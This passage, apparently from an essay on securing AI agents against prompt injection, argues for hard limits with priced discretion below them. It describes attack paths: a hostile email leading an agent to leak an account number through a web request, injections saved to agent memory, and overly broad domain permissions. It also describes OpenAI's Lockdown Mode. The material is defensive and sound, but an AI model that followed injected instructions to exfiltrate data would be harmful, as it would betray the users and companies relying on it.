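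Dongol's proofs apply worst-case reasoning to the model instead of to q, by letting the attacker choose which text the model follows. Marking untrusted text is then useless, because the model might follow it anyway. This assumption is far more pessimistic than the behavior researchers have measured in real models. It is reasonable when the possible harm is a stolen customer database, but would be excessive when the harm is a misleading summary.

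### Hard limits with discretion below them

A company can use hard limits for severe actions and price the risk of the rest. Financial firms commonly treat their own traders this way. A trader sets prices using his own judgment, but the firm limits how large a position he can build, however attractive the trades look to him. The limit protects the firm when his judgment is wrong, so it can't depend on that judgment.

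OpenAI describes the same arrangement for customer service. A human or AI representative decides which complaints deserve a refund, and separate software limits how much any customer can receive. The company expects people to fool the representative sometimes, and the limit caps the loss when they do.

As suggested earlier, the invoice agent could have a hard limit that lets it pay only accounts already on file. Within that limit, it would still decide which emails to record, which to answer and which to pass on for a phone call. The call still matters because an employee has to decide whether to change the account.

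Pricing can suggest where the limit should start. In the earlier example, a company with 160 genuine requests and no forgeries still could not rule out a hostile share of 1.9%. At that share, with $20 to gain, acting without a check is worthwhile only if a forgery would cost less than about $1,000. For larger sums, the agent would need a lower q than the company's records can establish, so the company may as well forbid unchecked payments of that size outright. With a good check, the limit can be much higher.

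### Where the line is hard to draw

An action that looks minor can do serious harm in combination with others. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent that can only read the inbox is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages. An agent with both abilities can read a hostile email and then leak an account number in a web request. A company therefore can't conclude that a set of tools is safe by classifying each tool separately.

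Permissions can also be broader than they look. Anthropic found that approving a web domain gives an agent access to every function on that domain, which may include uploading files to someone else's account. Similarly, if an agent saves a note containing an injection to its memory, it will read the injection again in every later session, perhaps when it has more powerful tools.

Severity also depends on the user. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people such as executives and security staff, which OpenAI considers unnecessary for most users. Lockdown Mode blocks the main routes by which a prompt injection could send data out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of it because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings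 don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still read injections, and they can make an answer wrong. The mode also turns off live web access, live connections to other services and Agent Mode. Administrators of business accounts can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, but for each exception they must judge again what an attacker could do with it.
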